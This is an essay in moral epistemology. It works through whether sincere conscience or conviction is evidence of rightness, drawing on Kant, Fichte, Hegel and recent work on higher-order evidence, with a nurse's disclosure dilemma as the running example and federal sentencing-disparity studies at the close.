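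Knappik and Mayr defend Kant by arguing that he sets demanding conditions for a moral judgement. The agent must hold a view about the act, be certain of it, and have examined the case diligently. She is certain, in the sense they find in Kant, when *as far as she can tell* reason obliges her to accept the view. Any doubt, whether a definite belief or a nagging feeling, destroys this kind of certainty. So if the nurse thinks that she is uncertain about R, she is uncertain about R. If she has no doubts left, then as far as she can tell the case needs no further examination, and on their reading Kant requires no more diligence than that. It follows that she can't be wrong for long about whether she has made a moral judgement in this sense.

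The argument works only because of the words "as far as one can tell". Knappik and Mayr accept that a person can be certain in this sense of something false, and that she can be wrong about whether she really considered everything. They also accept that Kant's claim fails for past acts, because someone who asks a year later whether she judged conscientiously has to rely on her memory, and that most philosophers now reject the argument's starting assumption, that we cannot be wrong about what we judge. Kahn, in *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, calls Kant's claim a very specific one that does not bear on the problem of moral knowledge. This seems right, since a nurse who passes Kant's test learns that she has finished judging but learns nothing about R.

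The nurse can still learn something by failing the test. Knappik and Mayr describe a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to imprison civilians who have taken no part in the fighting. The soldier knows that he should normally obey, but also that the officer may have no authority to give this order and that the civilians will suffer serious harm. Until he has settled these questions, he has no moral judgement in Kant's sense, whatever he tells himself. Similarly, if a colleague raises an objection that the nurse cannot answer, she has a doubt, and on Kant's account she cannot claim a clear conscience. But the test detects only the doubts she notices.

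Kant also describes conscience as a court inside the mind, but he points out that if the accused were also the judge, the accuser would always lose. He concludes that a person has to think of someone else as the judge of her actions, either an actual person or an ideal one whom her reason makes up. An actual colleague would suit the nurse better than an ideal judge, because she would have to use her own ideas of harm and deception to imagine what the ideal judge would say.

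### The inquisitor

Kant tests his view on an inquisitor who has to decide whether to condemn to death a heretic who is otherwise a good citizen. The inquisitor is firmly convinced that God permits him to put unbelievers to death, and perhaps requires it. Kant says that if the inquisitor acts on this conviction, he acts without conscience, rather than following a mistaken conscience.

Kant's reason is that the inquisitor could never be quite certain that he was not doing wrong. Kant thinks it is certain that killing a man for his religious faith is wrong unless God has ordered it in some extraordinary way. But the inquisitor's only evidence of such an order is historical documents, which human beings wrote and interpreted. Even if God seemed to give him the order directly, as Abraham believed God had ordered him to kill his son, the inquisitor might be mistaken. So he risks committing a terrible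 wrong by acting on a belief that might be false. Kant's general principle is that one ought to risk nothing that may be wrong. He opposes it to *probabilism*, the view that merely thinking an act may well be right is enough to permit it.

One might object that a man brought up among inquisitors could lose every trace of doubt. He would then pass the test that Knappik and Mayr describe, and Kant would have to say that his conscience was in order. Knappik and Mayr suggest that Kant is making a psychological claim, that nobody can deceive himself so completely that he has no doubt at all when a man's life is at stake. They allow that people may manage it when less is at stake. Kant offers no evidence for this claim, and the history of religious persecution gives some reason to doubt it. His criticism is more convincing if we take it to mean that the inquisitor should have doubted the divine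 command, whether or not he did, because he had poor evidence for it and excellent reason to think that killing the man was wrong.

The nurse would find the principle hard to apply. In Kant's view, the inquisitor has a safe choice, because letting the heretic live breaks no duty he can be certain of. But for the nurse, telling the patient tonight may break the rule against harm, and waiting may break the rule against deception. If she may do nothing that might be wrong, she may neither tell the patient nor wait. The principle helps someone who is unsure whether an act is permitted and could simply not do it, but it gives no answer when every option might be wrong.

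### Fichte's feeling of certainty

Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a younger philosopher who began from Kant's ideas, seems to have given conviction much more authority. In his *System of Ethics* (1798), he says that only one of the things a person could do in a given situation is her duty, and he asks how she can tell which. His answer, quoted in Ware's *Fichte on Conscience* (2017), is that whatever an inner feeling confirms is a duty, and that this feeling "never errs so long as we simply pay heed to its voice".

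For Kant, conscience tells the nurse only that she has judged, but for Fichte, her feeling of certainty seems to tell her that she has judged correctly. If so, it is her duty to wait because she feels certain that it is, and if she had felt certain of the opposite, it would have been her duty to tell the patient at once. Ware compares this with a familiar objection to the view that God's commands make acts right. If nothing guides the commands, what is right depends on God's whim. On Fichte's view, it would depend on the whims of each person's conscience.

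Ware thinks Fichte meant something more modest. He finds two stages in the *System of Ethics*. First the agent uses her judgement to search the possible acts for the one that best serves the final end of morality, which Fichte calls the self-sufficiency of reason. Once she has found it, she turns to her conscience to check whether she is convinced that this act is her duty. Fichte says outright that only judgement, not conscience, provides the content of duty. He also quotes with approval the passage in which Kant describes conscience as reason judging itself.

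Ware explains that Fichte relies on a feeling to answer the second question in order to stop a regress. If the nurse had to *judge* whether she is convinced that waiting is right, she could then ask whether she is convinced that she is convinced, and so on without end, and she would never act. A feeling can end the series because she does not have to infer it from anything. Fichte describes it as a feeling of harmony between how things are and what her drives demand. On this reading, he holds that the feeling is trustworthy but allows that the judgement behind it may be incorrect.

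### Hegel's reply

G. W. F. Hegel, in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), describes a person who takes his own conviction to be what makes an act his duty. He does not name Fichte in these paragraphs, but many readers have taken Fichte to be the target. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Duty, considered simply as duty, has no content. "Do your duty" neither requires nor forbids any particular act.
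2. Any real situation has many sides, and several specific duties bear on it. None of them is absolute, so the agent has to choose between them.
3. If his conviction is the measure of duty, nothing outside him can guide the choice. It has to come from his own impulses and inclinations, and he can attach the conviction of duty to whatever they suggest.
4. Suppose that a man increases his property in a certain way. He has a duty to support himself and his family and to be able to help people in need. He sees that his act fulfils this duty, and he is convinced that it is right. Other people look at other sides of the same act and call it fraud.
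5. They cannot correct him by saying that he should have attended to a different duty, because every specific duty has the same standing as the one he chose. If they appeal to the general good, he can reply that he will be more use to others when he is richer.
6. The other people are as free as he is to decide what counts as duty. They can see what he did, but he is not bound by any specific duty that they might find in it. So they cannot tell whether his conscience is good or wicked.

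Hegel adds the case of a man whom others call a coward. The man can say that he has a duty to stay alive and remain useful to his neighbours. Hegel remarks that any reasonably intelligent coward would think of this defence.

The argument is a good one against anyone who actually makes conviction the measure of right. If conviction makes an action right, a swindler who has convinced himself that his swindle is right does nothing wrong, and his victims have no grounds for complaint that he must accept. Someone could accept this consequence, but she could then no longer use the word "right" to distinguish some sincere acts from others.

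It is less clear that the argument works against Fichte. In the third step, Hegel assumes that if duty has no content, only the agent's inclinations can supply one. Wood, in *Fichte's Deduction of the Moral Principle*, agrees that nothing about what we ought to do follows from Fichte's moral principle on its own, which sounds like Hegel's first step. But he points out that Fichte gives a separate argument that the principle can be applied. *Deriving Duties* (2024) describes how Fichte arrives at specific duties by reflecting on what it takes to be a self. If this works, the man in Hegel's example could be thoroughly convinced and still be wrong by Fichte's own standard. Hegel later took back part of the charge. Ware quotes Hegel's remark in the *Philosophy of Right* (1820) that Fichte cannot be said to have made a person's arbitrary will into a practical principle. Hegel goes on to associate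 that fault with the Romantic writer Friedrich von Schlegel.

Fichte can escape Hegel's objection only by giving up the stronger claim that the feeling of certainty settles what is right, because that claim puts Hegel's swindler in the right. If judgement supplies the content of duty, and judgement can err, then a person can feel certain about an act that is wrong. Her certainty shows that she has finished deliberating, and it might be some evidence that she deliberated well, but it does not make the act right. Without the stronger claim, Fichte's view is close to Kant's.

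Unlike the swindler, the nurse can't present just any act as required, because the rules she shares with her colleagues have content. But the two rules are unranked, so she can often find some aspect of an act that one of them favours. If she had told the patient that the scan was clear, she could have said that she was preventing serious harm. The man in Hegel's example does the same when he appeals to a real duty that everybody accepts and ignores the rest.

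The nurse's colleagues can make a reply that Hegel does not allow for in his fifth step. She accepts the truth rule and says that she followed it, so they are not urging some other duty on her when they mention it. She therefore owes them an account of how she followed it. The sixth step is also weaker than it looks. The property owner's neighbours can look at his accounts, ask the buyers what he told them and find out whether he cheated anyone, even if nobody can see whether his conscience is good or wicked. Similarly, the colleagues can find out what the patient understood without knowing the nurse's motives.

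### Assurance, accusation and forgiveness

Hegel goes on to say that if other people cannot read a man's conscience in his acts, he has to tell them about it. He assures them that he acts from conviction, they assure him of the same, and each accepts the other's word. Among people who think that conviction makes an act right, it would make no sense to ask whether the act *really* was a duty. Hegel says, with some sarcasm, that they spend their time rejoicing in the purity of one another's intentions. In the same way, the four nurses on the ward could all agree that everybody meant well without discussing what the patient was led to believe.

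Some members of this community avoid acting, for fear of spoiling their inner purity. Hegel calls such a person a "beautiful soul" and thinks he slowly fades away. Others do act, and their actions reveal their own interests. An observer who cares about duty in general calls such an agent evil, and also a hypocrite, because he claimed to be doing his duty. Hegel has some sympathy with this judgement. He says a man who claims to treat others according to a law and conscience of *his own* is admitting that he wrongs them, since a law that bound everybody would not be his alone.

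Hegel criticises the observer too. The observer appeals to his own law, which the agent does not recognise, so his condemnation shows only that there are two laws and that neither has everybody's agreement. He has also done nothing himself, yet he wants people to admire his fine words as if they were deeds. Finally, he explains the act by its motives, so if it brought the agent glory, he says that the agent wanted fame. Hegel answers with the saying that no man is a hero to his valet, and adds that the reason lies in the valet, who sees only someone who eats, drinks and gets dressed.

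This last criticism is useful on the ward. Suppose a colleague says that the nurse kept quiet only to spare herself a painful conversation. That may be true, but if she had told the patient, the same colleague could have said that she wanted to get the secret off her chest. Hegel observes that everyone who acts has interests of their own, so any act can be explained this way. The colleague could allege a selfish motive equally well whatever the nurse did, so the accusation has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is no evidence that she did wrong. The colleague would need something more specific, such as a record of her putting off bad news when no patient stood to gain from the delay.

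In Hegel's story the agent now notices that the observer is just like him. He confesses, and expects the observer to confess in return. At first the observer refuses and stays coldly silent, which Hegel thinks puts him in the wrong. Eventually he relents, gives up his one-sided judgement as the agent has given up his one-sided act, and forgives the agent. "The wounds of the spirit heal and leave no scars behind," Hegel writes, describing their reconciliation as God appearing among them.

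Hegel's account of forgiveness does not clearly give a verdict on what the agent did. He says at first that the forgiving observer recognises as good what he had called bad. If we take this literally, the observer has changed his mind about the act without being given a reason to, since he has learned only that he is no better than the agent. He may have lost the right to look down on the agent, but his judgement of the act could still be correct, just as a thief can be correct that someone else has stolen something. Hegel then corrects himself and says that the observer "lets go" of the distinction between good and bad, which would mean that the observer has stopped asking whether the act was good.

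Suppose the same thing happens on the ward. The nurse admits she was partly dreading the conversation. Her colleague admits he has given patients the same sort of answer himself, and that he rather enjoyed catching her out. They forgive each other, and they still disagree about R. Her admission is relevant to R because it suggests dread may have affected her judgement, but it would have been just as relevant if he had refused to forgive her.

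Hegel could fairly reply that he wanted to explain how two people who each treat their own conscience as final can come to live under a common standard, not to settle disputes of this kind. For that, each has to stop treating his own certainty as the measure of what is right, which they do when they confess and forgive. This helps, because once a colleague stops accusing the nurse and she stops defending herself, he can tell her what he thinks the patient understood and she can listen, though they still have to find out whether he is correct.

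*The Phenomenology of Mind* also leaves out the people who may have been wronged. Confession and forgiveness pass between the agent and the observer, and nobody asks the people who bought from the man accused of fraud. Similarly, if the nurse deceived anyone, she deceived the patient, and her colleague cannot forgive her on his behalf. After the patient hears his result in the morning, the nurse or her colleague could ask him what he thought she meant.

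## Is an agent's own belief evidence that it is right?

Suppose someone telephones a hospital administrator about the ward and says only that a nurse had to apply the two rules, thought hard about it, and sincerely believes she did the right thing. The caller doesn't describe the patient, the scan or the conversation. Whether the administrator can learn anything about R from this call depends on how often nurses like her approve of right acts and how often they approve of wrong ones.

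If they approve of 80 per cent of right acts and only 20 per cent of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio of their approval is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. An administrator who started with even odds on R should now think it 80 per cent likely, and one who started with odds of 1 to 4 should now think it 50 per cent likely. A fanatic would be equally convinced whether his act was right or wrong, so his conviction has a ratio of 1 and the administrator should ignore it. If somebody usually gets such questions wrong, the ratio is below 1, and their approval is evidence against the act.

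The administrator needs to know how well a nurse judges right acts and wrong acts separately, because her overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose four out of five acts on her ward are right and she approves of every act she hears about. She is right 80 per cent of the time, but her ratio is 1, like the fanatic's.

The nurse's sincerity matters to the administrator because he can't tell whether she believes R if she might be lying. But her sincerity shows only what she believes, and the fanatic is sincere too. Her confidence helps him judge whether R is true only if she tends to be more confident when she is right.

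### Counting the same reasons twice

Unlike the administrator, the nurse has her reasons as well as her belief. She knows what the patient asked, what she answered and how frightened he was. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) uses E for a person's evidence and J for the fact that she has made a judgement based on it. He asks whether she then has both E and J as evidence, only E, or only J.

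The question is hard because other people can treat J as evidence, so it seems the nurse should be able to as well. But she reached her judgement only because of E, so she seems to count the same evidence twice if she uses both. She can hardly avoid this by ignoring E, since she has it.

Suppose she starts with even odds on R, and what she knows about the patient favours R by 3 to 1. She should be 75 per cent confident. She then reflects that she is the sort of nurse whose approval has a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplies by that as well, and gets odds of 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. Yet she has learned nothing more about the patient. We can find the mistake by writing out the ratio for E and J together:

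P(E and J | R) / P(E and J | not R) = [P(E | R) / P(E | not R)] × [P(J | E and R) / P(J | E and not R)]

The first factor on the right is 3. The second is the probability that she would make this judgement, given E, if R is true, divided by the same probability if R is false. If her only basis for the judgement was E, she would have made the same judgement whether or not R is true, so the second factor is 1. The administrator can use the figure of 4 because he doesn't have E.

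Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Is evidence about one's own doxastic states inert?*, gives two examples of this kind of mistake ("doxastic states" are beliefs and degrees of confidence). In the first, someone reads −15°C on a thermometer, looks at it again a moment later, and becomes more confident that it is −15°C outside. In the second, she hears the temperature from Laura and becomes more confident when she hears it from Dave, although she knows that Dave repeats whatever Laura says about the weather.

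The nurse could avoid the mistake by saying that one of the two *screens off* the other, meaning that once she has the one, the other adds nothing. Weatherson gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at the scene of a crime. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they show that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there at the time of the crime, the fingerprints add no further evidence of guilt.

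### The reasons without the belief

One option is to say that E screens off J. Kelly gives an argument for this in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, while discussing how much weight to give another person's opinion. Suppose you and I have the same evidence, and you believe a hypothesis because of it. When you list your reasons, you include the evidence but not the fact that you believe the hypothesis. If you came to doubt that the evidence was good enough, you wouldn't keep believing the hypothesis because you already believed it. So if I count your belief as a further reason, I am treating as evidence something you don't treat as evidence yourself.

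This fits how the nurse would argue. If a colleague asks why she was right to wait, she will say that the patient would have lain awake all night with nobody to answer his questions. It would be strange for her to give her own belief that she was right as a further reason.

Kelly compares belief to a driver's age. An insurance company charges teenagers more because teenagers as a group drive recklessly. If it could find out exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would no longer need his age. Similarly, a court may accept a transcript when the original document is missing, but not when it has the original.

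Some philosophers accept epistemic conservatism, the view that a person may go on believing what she already believes until she finds a positive reason to stop. According to Kelly, conservatives usually claim that she doesn't need a reason to carry on, not that her believing something gives her a reason to believe it. On that reading, conservatism doesn't turn the nurse's belief into a reason.

Kelly does not think his argument is decisive. He accepts that a reasonable person's belief based on E is evidence about what E supports, but leaves open whether it is also evidence about the hypothesis itself. On a factual question, what the evidence supports can easily differ from what is true, since the evidence may strongly favour rain on a day that stays dry. The two are harder to separate in the nurse's case. If she and her colleagues agreed about every fact, the only open question about R would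 be what those facts and the two rules together support. Anything that showed what her reasons support would then also bear on whether R is true.

### The belief without the reasons

The opposite option is that J screens off E, so the nurse should view her own verdict as the administrator does. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether she should. I treat you as a thermometer when I use your beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. If I should treat myself the same way, it seems I can't trust my convictions over yours unless I already had reason to think I was more likely to be right. White suggests that some facts about probability may make this predicament less bad than it looks.

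Unlike two thermometers that read 37°C and 39°C, the nurse can give reasons for her judgement, and it is unclear why she should have to disregard them. Weatherson discusses an earlier argument of White's that raises the same difficulty. One person takes a pill that has an even chance of giving her a true belief about some question. Another learns that rational people who look at the evidence on the question reach opposite conclusions, then looks at it herself and reaches one of them. White asks whether the second person is any more likely to be right. Weatherson answers that she is much better off, because she has reasons, can defend her belief, and knows what would make her give it up. He thinks White's comparison works only if the second person's judgement has replaced her evidence.

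Weatherson offers several arguments that an agent's judgement never replaces the evidence it was based on. In one of his cases, a doctor called Helen has been on duty for twelve hours. In the story, doctors at that stage of a shift are usually too cautious about their diagnoses. Helen is immune to this, but she has no reason to think so. She concludes from a patient's symptoms that he probably needs 100 micrograms of a certain drug. The symptoms have other realistic explanations, which further tests would rule out, and if one of them were correct, the drug would harm him. If her only evidence were that she had made this judgement, she could reason that a doctor in her state has judged the drug to be probably right, that such doctors are too cautious, and that she can therefore skip the tests. Weatherson thinks this would be horrible medical practice. Facts about tired doctors don't remove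 her evidence that the drug might harm this patient.

The case is less decisive than it looks, because it concerns what Helen should do rather than how confident she should be. Suppose the facts about drowsy doctors ought to raise her confidence from 80 to 90 per cent. A one in ten chance of harming the patient may still be enough to require the tests. If so, she would be wrong to skip them even though she was right to become more confident.

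Weatherson's regress argument is harder to answer. Suppose the nurse's judgement J has replaced E as her evidence. If she then uses J to judge that R is true, she makes a new judgement, J′. If judgements screen off whatever they rest on, J′ screens off J. A judgement resting on J′ then screens off J′, and so on, until she has no evidence left.

Someone might reply that the regress is harmless as long as all these judgements agree. A rational person, on this proposal, makes only judgements that she would still make after learning that she had made them. Weatherson's counterexample is a man who predicts baseball games fairly well but knows that he is slightly overconfident. When his confidence in a result is *x*, the right confidence for someone who knew only that would be

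*x* + sin(2π*x*) / 50

If he is 75 per cent confident, the formula gives 73 per cent. If he moves to 73, it gives 71. It leaves only 0, 50 and 100 per cent unchanged. So under the proposal he should never be 70 per cent confident that a strong home team will beat a weak one, which is absurd, because strong teams usually win but sometimes lose.

Weatherson thinks it would be arbitrary to stop the regress at J by saying that J screens off E but nothing screens off J. He imagines a woman who knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. She has made mistakes in simple sums before, but she greatly overestimates how likely she is to have made one. If she corrects for her past mistakes, she should doubt that there are four pieces of fruit. If she then corrects for doubting herself too much, she should be fairly sure that there are four after all. Weatherson sees no reason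 to stop after the first correction, and thinks she should go by what she knows about the basket.

The regress is a good objection to the claim that a judgement always replaces the evidence behind it. We can learn less about the nurse from the basket example. Two and two obviously make four, but it is not obvious that her reasons establish R, so she has more cause to wonder whether she has weighed them correctly.

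If the evidence E still counts, even someone with a terrible record can sometimes trust his judgement. Andy Egan and Adam Elga write that one of them tends to take the wrong road, even when he second-guesses his first instinct. They conclude that he should suspend judgement at an unfamiliar junction, since any confidence in turning left would be evidence that he should turn right. Weatherson supposes that he first asks nine experts, who all tell him to turn left, and he agrees. His agreement counts slightly against turning left, but their advice easily outweighs it.

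Weatherson also accepts that what a person should do can differ from what she should believe she should do. In his example, Frances believes, correctly, that she may lie to stop someone from doing a serious wrong. At university, brilliant Kantian professors give her stronger arguments against lying than she can give for it. Then a man with an axe comes to the door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks Frances should lie, because that is the right thing to do, but should believe that lying is wrong, because she has excellent evidence for it from experts. Aquinas would object that she acts badly if she goes against her own judgement. Frances also can't use Weatherson's reasoning to decide what to tell the man, because it depends on his stipulation that lying is right, and she doesn't know that it is.

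### When your own opinion is news

Even if J cannot replace E, it might still add something to it, and Lasonen-Aarnio argues that it sometimes does. She starts from the popular view that a friend's opinion can be evidence even when you have all the evidence your friend has. If someone speaks to you in French and your French is rusty, it helps to ask your friends what they think the speaker said, even though you heard every word. A friend's opinion can likewise help you see what your shared evidence supports, and Lasonen-Aarnio asks why your own opinion could not do the same.

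An agent's own belief doesn't seem to be evidence that the agent is right, and the obvious reason is that the agent already has the belief. Lasonen-Aarnio quotes David Christensen's example of doing a sum in his head and getting 43. Reflecting that he got 43 shouldn't make him any more confident in the answer, but learning that a reliable friend also got 43 should.

She replies that people do not always know what they think, or how strongly they think it. Her example is Chandra, who has spent his life predicting elections. A trustworthy angel tells him that he slightly underestimates the chances of candidates running for a second term, and that he will keep doing so even now that he knows. Chandra then learns that he is 80 per cent confident that Obama will win a second term. It seems he should become more confident, because he has reason to think 80 per cent is too low.

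Chandra has special information about his own bias, but Lasonen-Aarnio also argues that learning your own opinion can be informative if you merely think you are fairly reliable. Suppose you know that your evidence makes some claim either likely or unlikely, but you aren't sure which. You think that in either case you are more than 50 per cent likely to have the matching opinion. You then find that you are confident of the claim. You were more than 50 per cent likely to be confident if the evidence made the claim likely, and less than 50 per cent likely if it made the claim unlikely. The likelihood ratio is therefore above 1, so your confidence is evidence that your evidence makes the claim likely.

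Lasonen-Aarnio argues that if learning how confident you are in a claim makes you surer that your confidence is right, it can also be evidence for the claim itself. In her example, you are looking from a distance at a clock with no markings, and you can place the minute hand only to within two minutes either way. The hand is at 20 past, so you spread your confidence equally over the five positions from 18 to 22. You should then be 60 per cent confident that the hand is at 19, 20 or 21. If it had been at 18, you would have spread your confidence over 16 to 20, which includes only two of those three positions, so you should have been 40 per cent confident. The same is true of 22. Among the positions you consider possible, then, 60 per cent is the right figure only if the hand is at 19, 20 or 21. If learning that you are 60 per cent confident makes you surer that this is the right figure, it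 should also make you surer that the hand is at one of those three positions, so you should not stay at 60 per cent.

The charge of double counting does not apply in every such case. Lasonen-Aarnio points out that a typed transcript can be useful even when you have the original, if the handwriting is bad and the typist was good at reading it. This weakens Kelly's comparison with the court, at least when a person finds it hard to tell what her evidence shows. It also explains why the second factor in the nurse's calculation might sometimes be above 1. I set it to 1 by assuming that she could see exactly what E supported.

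Usually, though, the nurse will gain little from this, because she already knows that she believes R and came to believe it by weighing the reasons she would now be checking. She would learn more from something she had not noticed about herself. For example, she might realise that she has been avoiding the patient's room since she spoke to him, which may mean she is less sure of R than she thought. Lasonen-Aarnio expects her argument to extend to feelings, so that learning that you feel revulsion towards an act could be evidence that the act is wrong. The nurse's avoidance would be evidence against R if she tends to avoid patients she has misled, but not if she avoids every frightened patient.

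Lasonen-Aarnio argues that even if the nurse's own belief can be evidence, she can't necessarily become as confident as she likes by consulting it again and again. Further looks need not add anything, and if they do, each may add less than the last. It is like measuring something repeatedly with the same device. Going over the case again may help the nurse catch a slip, but it won't help much against an error she makes every time.

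### How things seem

If a colleague keeps asking the nurse why her answer wasn't deceptive, she will eventually say that it just doesn't seem deceptive to her. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, Michael Huemer defends the view that all justification begins with how things seem. According to this view, which he calls *phenomenal conservatism*, it is rational to presume that things are as they seem until you have a reason to doubt it. Sensory experiences, memories and intuitions all count as seemings. On this view, the nurse may rely on her judgement about deception without first proving that she is a good judge of it.

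Huemer argues that the alternatives have strange consequences. If justification depended on whether a method was actually reliable, a brain in a vat with experiences just like ours would be irrational all the time. If it depended on anything else beyond appearances, two claims might seem equally correct to a person, and equally good in every other way she could think of, even though she ought to believe one and not the other. She would then have to say that she believed one of them for no apparent reason, which Huemer thinks no rational person could accept.

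Critics object that a seeming can have a bad source, such as an irrational belief that you have since forgotten. Huemer thinks you are still justified in believing what seems true. He compares this with reading in your diary that you stroked a black cat ten years ago. The entry may be false because you had an irrational belief on the day you wrote it, but if you have forgotten this, it is still rational to believe the entry. He would presumably say the same about the nurse if her old manager had changed what seemed deceptive to her, as long as she had no reason to suspect it.

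Huemer's view may well be correct about when a person is reasonable, but it doesn't give the nurse what the administrator was looking for. A fanatic's act seems right to him, so until he has some reason for doubt, he has the same initial justification as a good judge. Yet his conviction still has a likelihood ratio of 1. Under Huemer's principle, the nurse may start from how things seem to her, but she needs other evidence to find out how often things seem that way to her when they are false.

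### Marking your own work

If an agent marks her record of thirty past verdicts by her own present judgement, she will score well however bad a judge she is.

Huemer's principle may seem to let her mark her own judgements this way. If it seems to her that an act was right, she may presume that it was. She remembers judging it right, so she counts that judgement as correct. After thirty such steps she concludes that she is an excellent judge. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, which Lasonen-Aarnio defines as arguing that your faculties are reliable from premises that you know only by using those same faculties. Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen made the problem well known. Some philosophers think the procedure is faulty because it could never have shown that the person using it was unreliable.

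Lasonen-Aarnio gives a simpler example of circular reasoning. If you know that it is raining partly because you heard the BBC forecast, you can't use the rain to become more confident that the BBC predicted rain. You could if you had learned of the rain by looking out of the window.

The nurse could test herself more fairly by covering up her old verdicts and judging all thirty cases again, because this time she can fail. If she changes her verdict in ten cases, one of the two verdicts in each must be wrong, since the facts are the same. She has then made at least ten mistakes in sixty verdicts. But if all her verdicts match, she has shown only that she is consistent, and she may have made the same mistakes both times.

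To get a record that isn't circular, she would have to find the right answers without using the judgement she is testing. She could still use her other faculties, and Alston thought it impossible to do without one's faculties altogether. Suppose she writes down what she expects a patient to understand by her answer, and a colleague asks him the next morning what he took her to mean. She has to trust her ears and memory when she hears his reply, but not her prediction. She should write the prediction before she hears the reply, so that she can't adjust it to fit, and include patients who never complained, since otherwise she will count only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

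The record also has to cover both right and wrong acts. If she approved of 16 out of 20 right acts and 4 out of 20 wrong ones, her ratio is roughly 4, though so few cases can't give a precise estimate. The cases should resemble the one she is worried about. A good record on daytime decisions, with a doctor on the ward to explain a result, may not show how well she judges at night.

Patients can tell her what they understood, but this does not settle whether a few hours' false belief is worse than a night of terror. To test that part of her judgement, she would need other people to say which of her past acts were right. Those people would need to be good judges who reached their answers without knowing hers and who had not learned their standards from the same manager as she did.

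## How reliable are sincere moral judgements under shared rules?

The nurse has trouble testing her own judgement because she has no independent list of which acts were right. Researchers who study other people's moral judgements don't have one either, but they can measure whether different people reach the same verdict on a case, whether one person reaches the same verdict on it twice, and whether verdicts change with something irrelevant, such as the order of the cases.

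Consistent people can still be wrong. Suppose two nurses each approve of 80 per cent of right acts and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and make their mistakes independently. The probability that they disagree about an act is (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8), or 32 per cent. Two other nurses, also judging independently, approve of only 20 per cent of right acts and 80 per cent of wrong ones. They disagree 32 per cent of the time too, so someone who knew only how often each pair disagreed could not tell which pair was more reliable.

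But disagreement limits how accurate the judges can be. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so a pair who disagree about 32 per cent of cases must be wrong at least 16 per cent of the time on average. In a larger group, at least as many people are wrong as are in the minority. The ward splits three to one over R, so either 75 per cent of them are right or 25 per cent are. Agreement doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, since all four could have agreed and been wrong.

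### Fifty judges and twenty files

Criminal sentencing resembles the dispute on the ward because trained people apply the same law and often disagree about the result. Ordinary court records make it hard to tell whether two sentences differ because of the judges or the cases. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, avoided this problem by sending identical files to fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, including all 43 in active service there. The judges received about thirty files over six weeks. The first twenty came from real cases, with names, places and dates changed. The table shows the sentences in five of these cases.

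| Type of offence | Least severe | Median | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 3 years' prison | 10 years' prison, $50,000 fine | 20 years' prison, $65,000 fine |
| Bank robbery | 5 years' prison | 10 years' prison | 18 years' prison, $5,000 fine |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 4 years' probation | 3 years' prison | 7½ years' prison |
| Postal embezzlement | 1 year's probation | 2 months' prison, 1 year's probation | 1 year's prison |
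| Transporting stolen securities | 1 year's probation | 3 years' probation | 3 years' prison |

Many judges contributed to this spread, not just a few eccentric ones. In the extortion case, twelve of the 45 sentences were for 15 years or more, and another twelve were for 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the offender to prison. In the embezzlement case, at least half of the 48 judges chose prison and at least a quarter did not, so if there was a right answer about prison, at least a quarter of the judges got it wrong.

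Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in thirteen cases and found only three who were consistently harsh or consistently lenient. Of the 29 judges whose average rank was near the middle, 26 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. Each judge may have had a rational and consistent approach, but if so, the judges used several different approaches.

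Judges with more than five years on the bench disagreed about as widely as newer ones. Judges in one district had for years discussed each sentence with two colleagues before passing it. They still disagreed widely when they worked through these files alone, so the discussions had apparently not given them a common approach.

The experiment was artificial, since the judges never met a defendant and nobody went to prison as a result. A few judges passed sentences that the law did not allow, which suggests that they took less care than usual. Partridge and Eldridge thought the artificial setting probably exaggerated the disagreement only a little, because experienced judges sentencing for familiar crimes showed much the same spread. They added that parole would narrow the differences in practice, but in the extortion case the minimum time before parole still ranged from one year to six years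 and eight months.

Another reason to be careful in applying the results to the ward is that the judges could disagree without either misapplying a rule. The law at that time set wide limits and left the rest to the judge, so a 3-year sentence and a 20-year sentence could both be lawful. The nurse and her colleagues disagree about whether their rules permit what she did. Her case is more like the judges' choice between prison and probation, which also had only two answers, but the law often permitted both.

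### What the judges disagreed about

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, studied the causes of such differences. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges across the United States in 1979 and asked each to sentence sixteen imaginary offenders. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud, whether the offender had a record, and how much money was involved. The main results cover 208 judges.

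The researchers divided the variation in prison terms into three parts. Differences between the cases accounted for 45 per cent, and differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 21 per cent. The remaining 34 per cent came from particular combinations of judge and case, mostly because judges reacted differently to the same feature of a case. For example, some thought bank robbery much worse than fraud, and others thought it only a little worse. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which later wrote the federal guidelines, described a similar pattern in the 1974 results, in which some judges were lenient on drug traffickers and hard on white-collar offenders, and others were the reverse. Partridge and Eldridge had looked for groups of judges who were harsh and lenient in the same cases, but had found none by the time they wrote their report.

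The judges also disagreed about the purpose of the sentences, as Fuller's example of the truck in the park would suggest. Each judge named the main purpose of the sentence in four of the cases, from options that included deterring other people, reforming the offender and keeping him off the streets. A majority of judges chose the same purpose in only four of the sixteen cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets generally gave longer terms than those who wanted to reform him. But they named the purpose after choosing the sentence, so some may have picked a purpose to fit it.

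Among 116 of the judges, Clancy and colleagues also found that about 40 per cent of the variation in average prison terms was associated with such things as the judge's political outlook, region, and beliefs about how well the system was working. Southern judges gave heavier sentences than others, and liberal judges gave lighter ones than conservatives. A judge can hardly defend a sentence by citing the region he works in, as he could by citing his view of what punishment is for.

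Seven facts are fewer than a real judge would have, and the cases combined extremes, such as thefts of less than $1,000 or more than $100,000. Clancy and colleagues also say that they measured disagreement between judges, not how consistent each judge was over time. Each judge sentenced each offender only once, so some of what looks like a settled difference of opinion may reflect the judge's mood that day.

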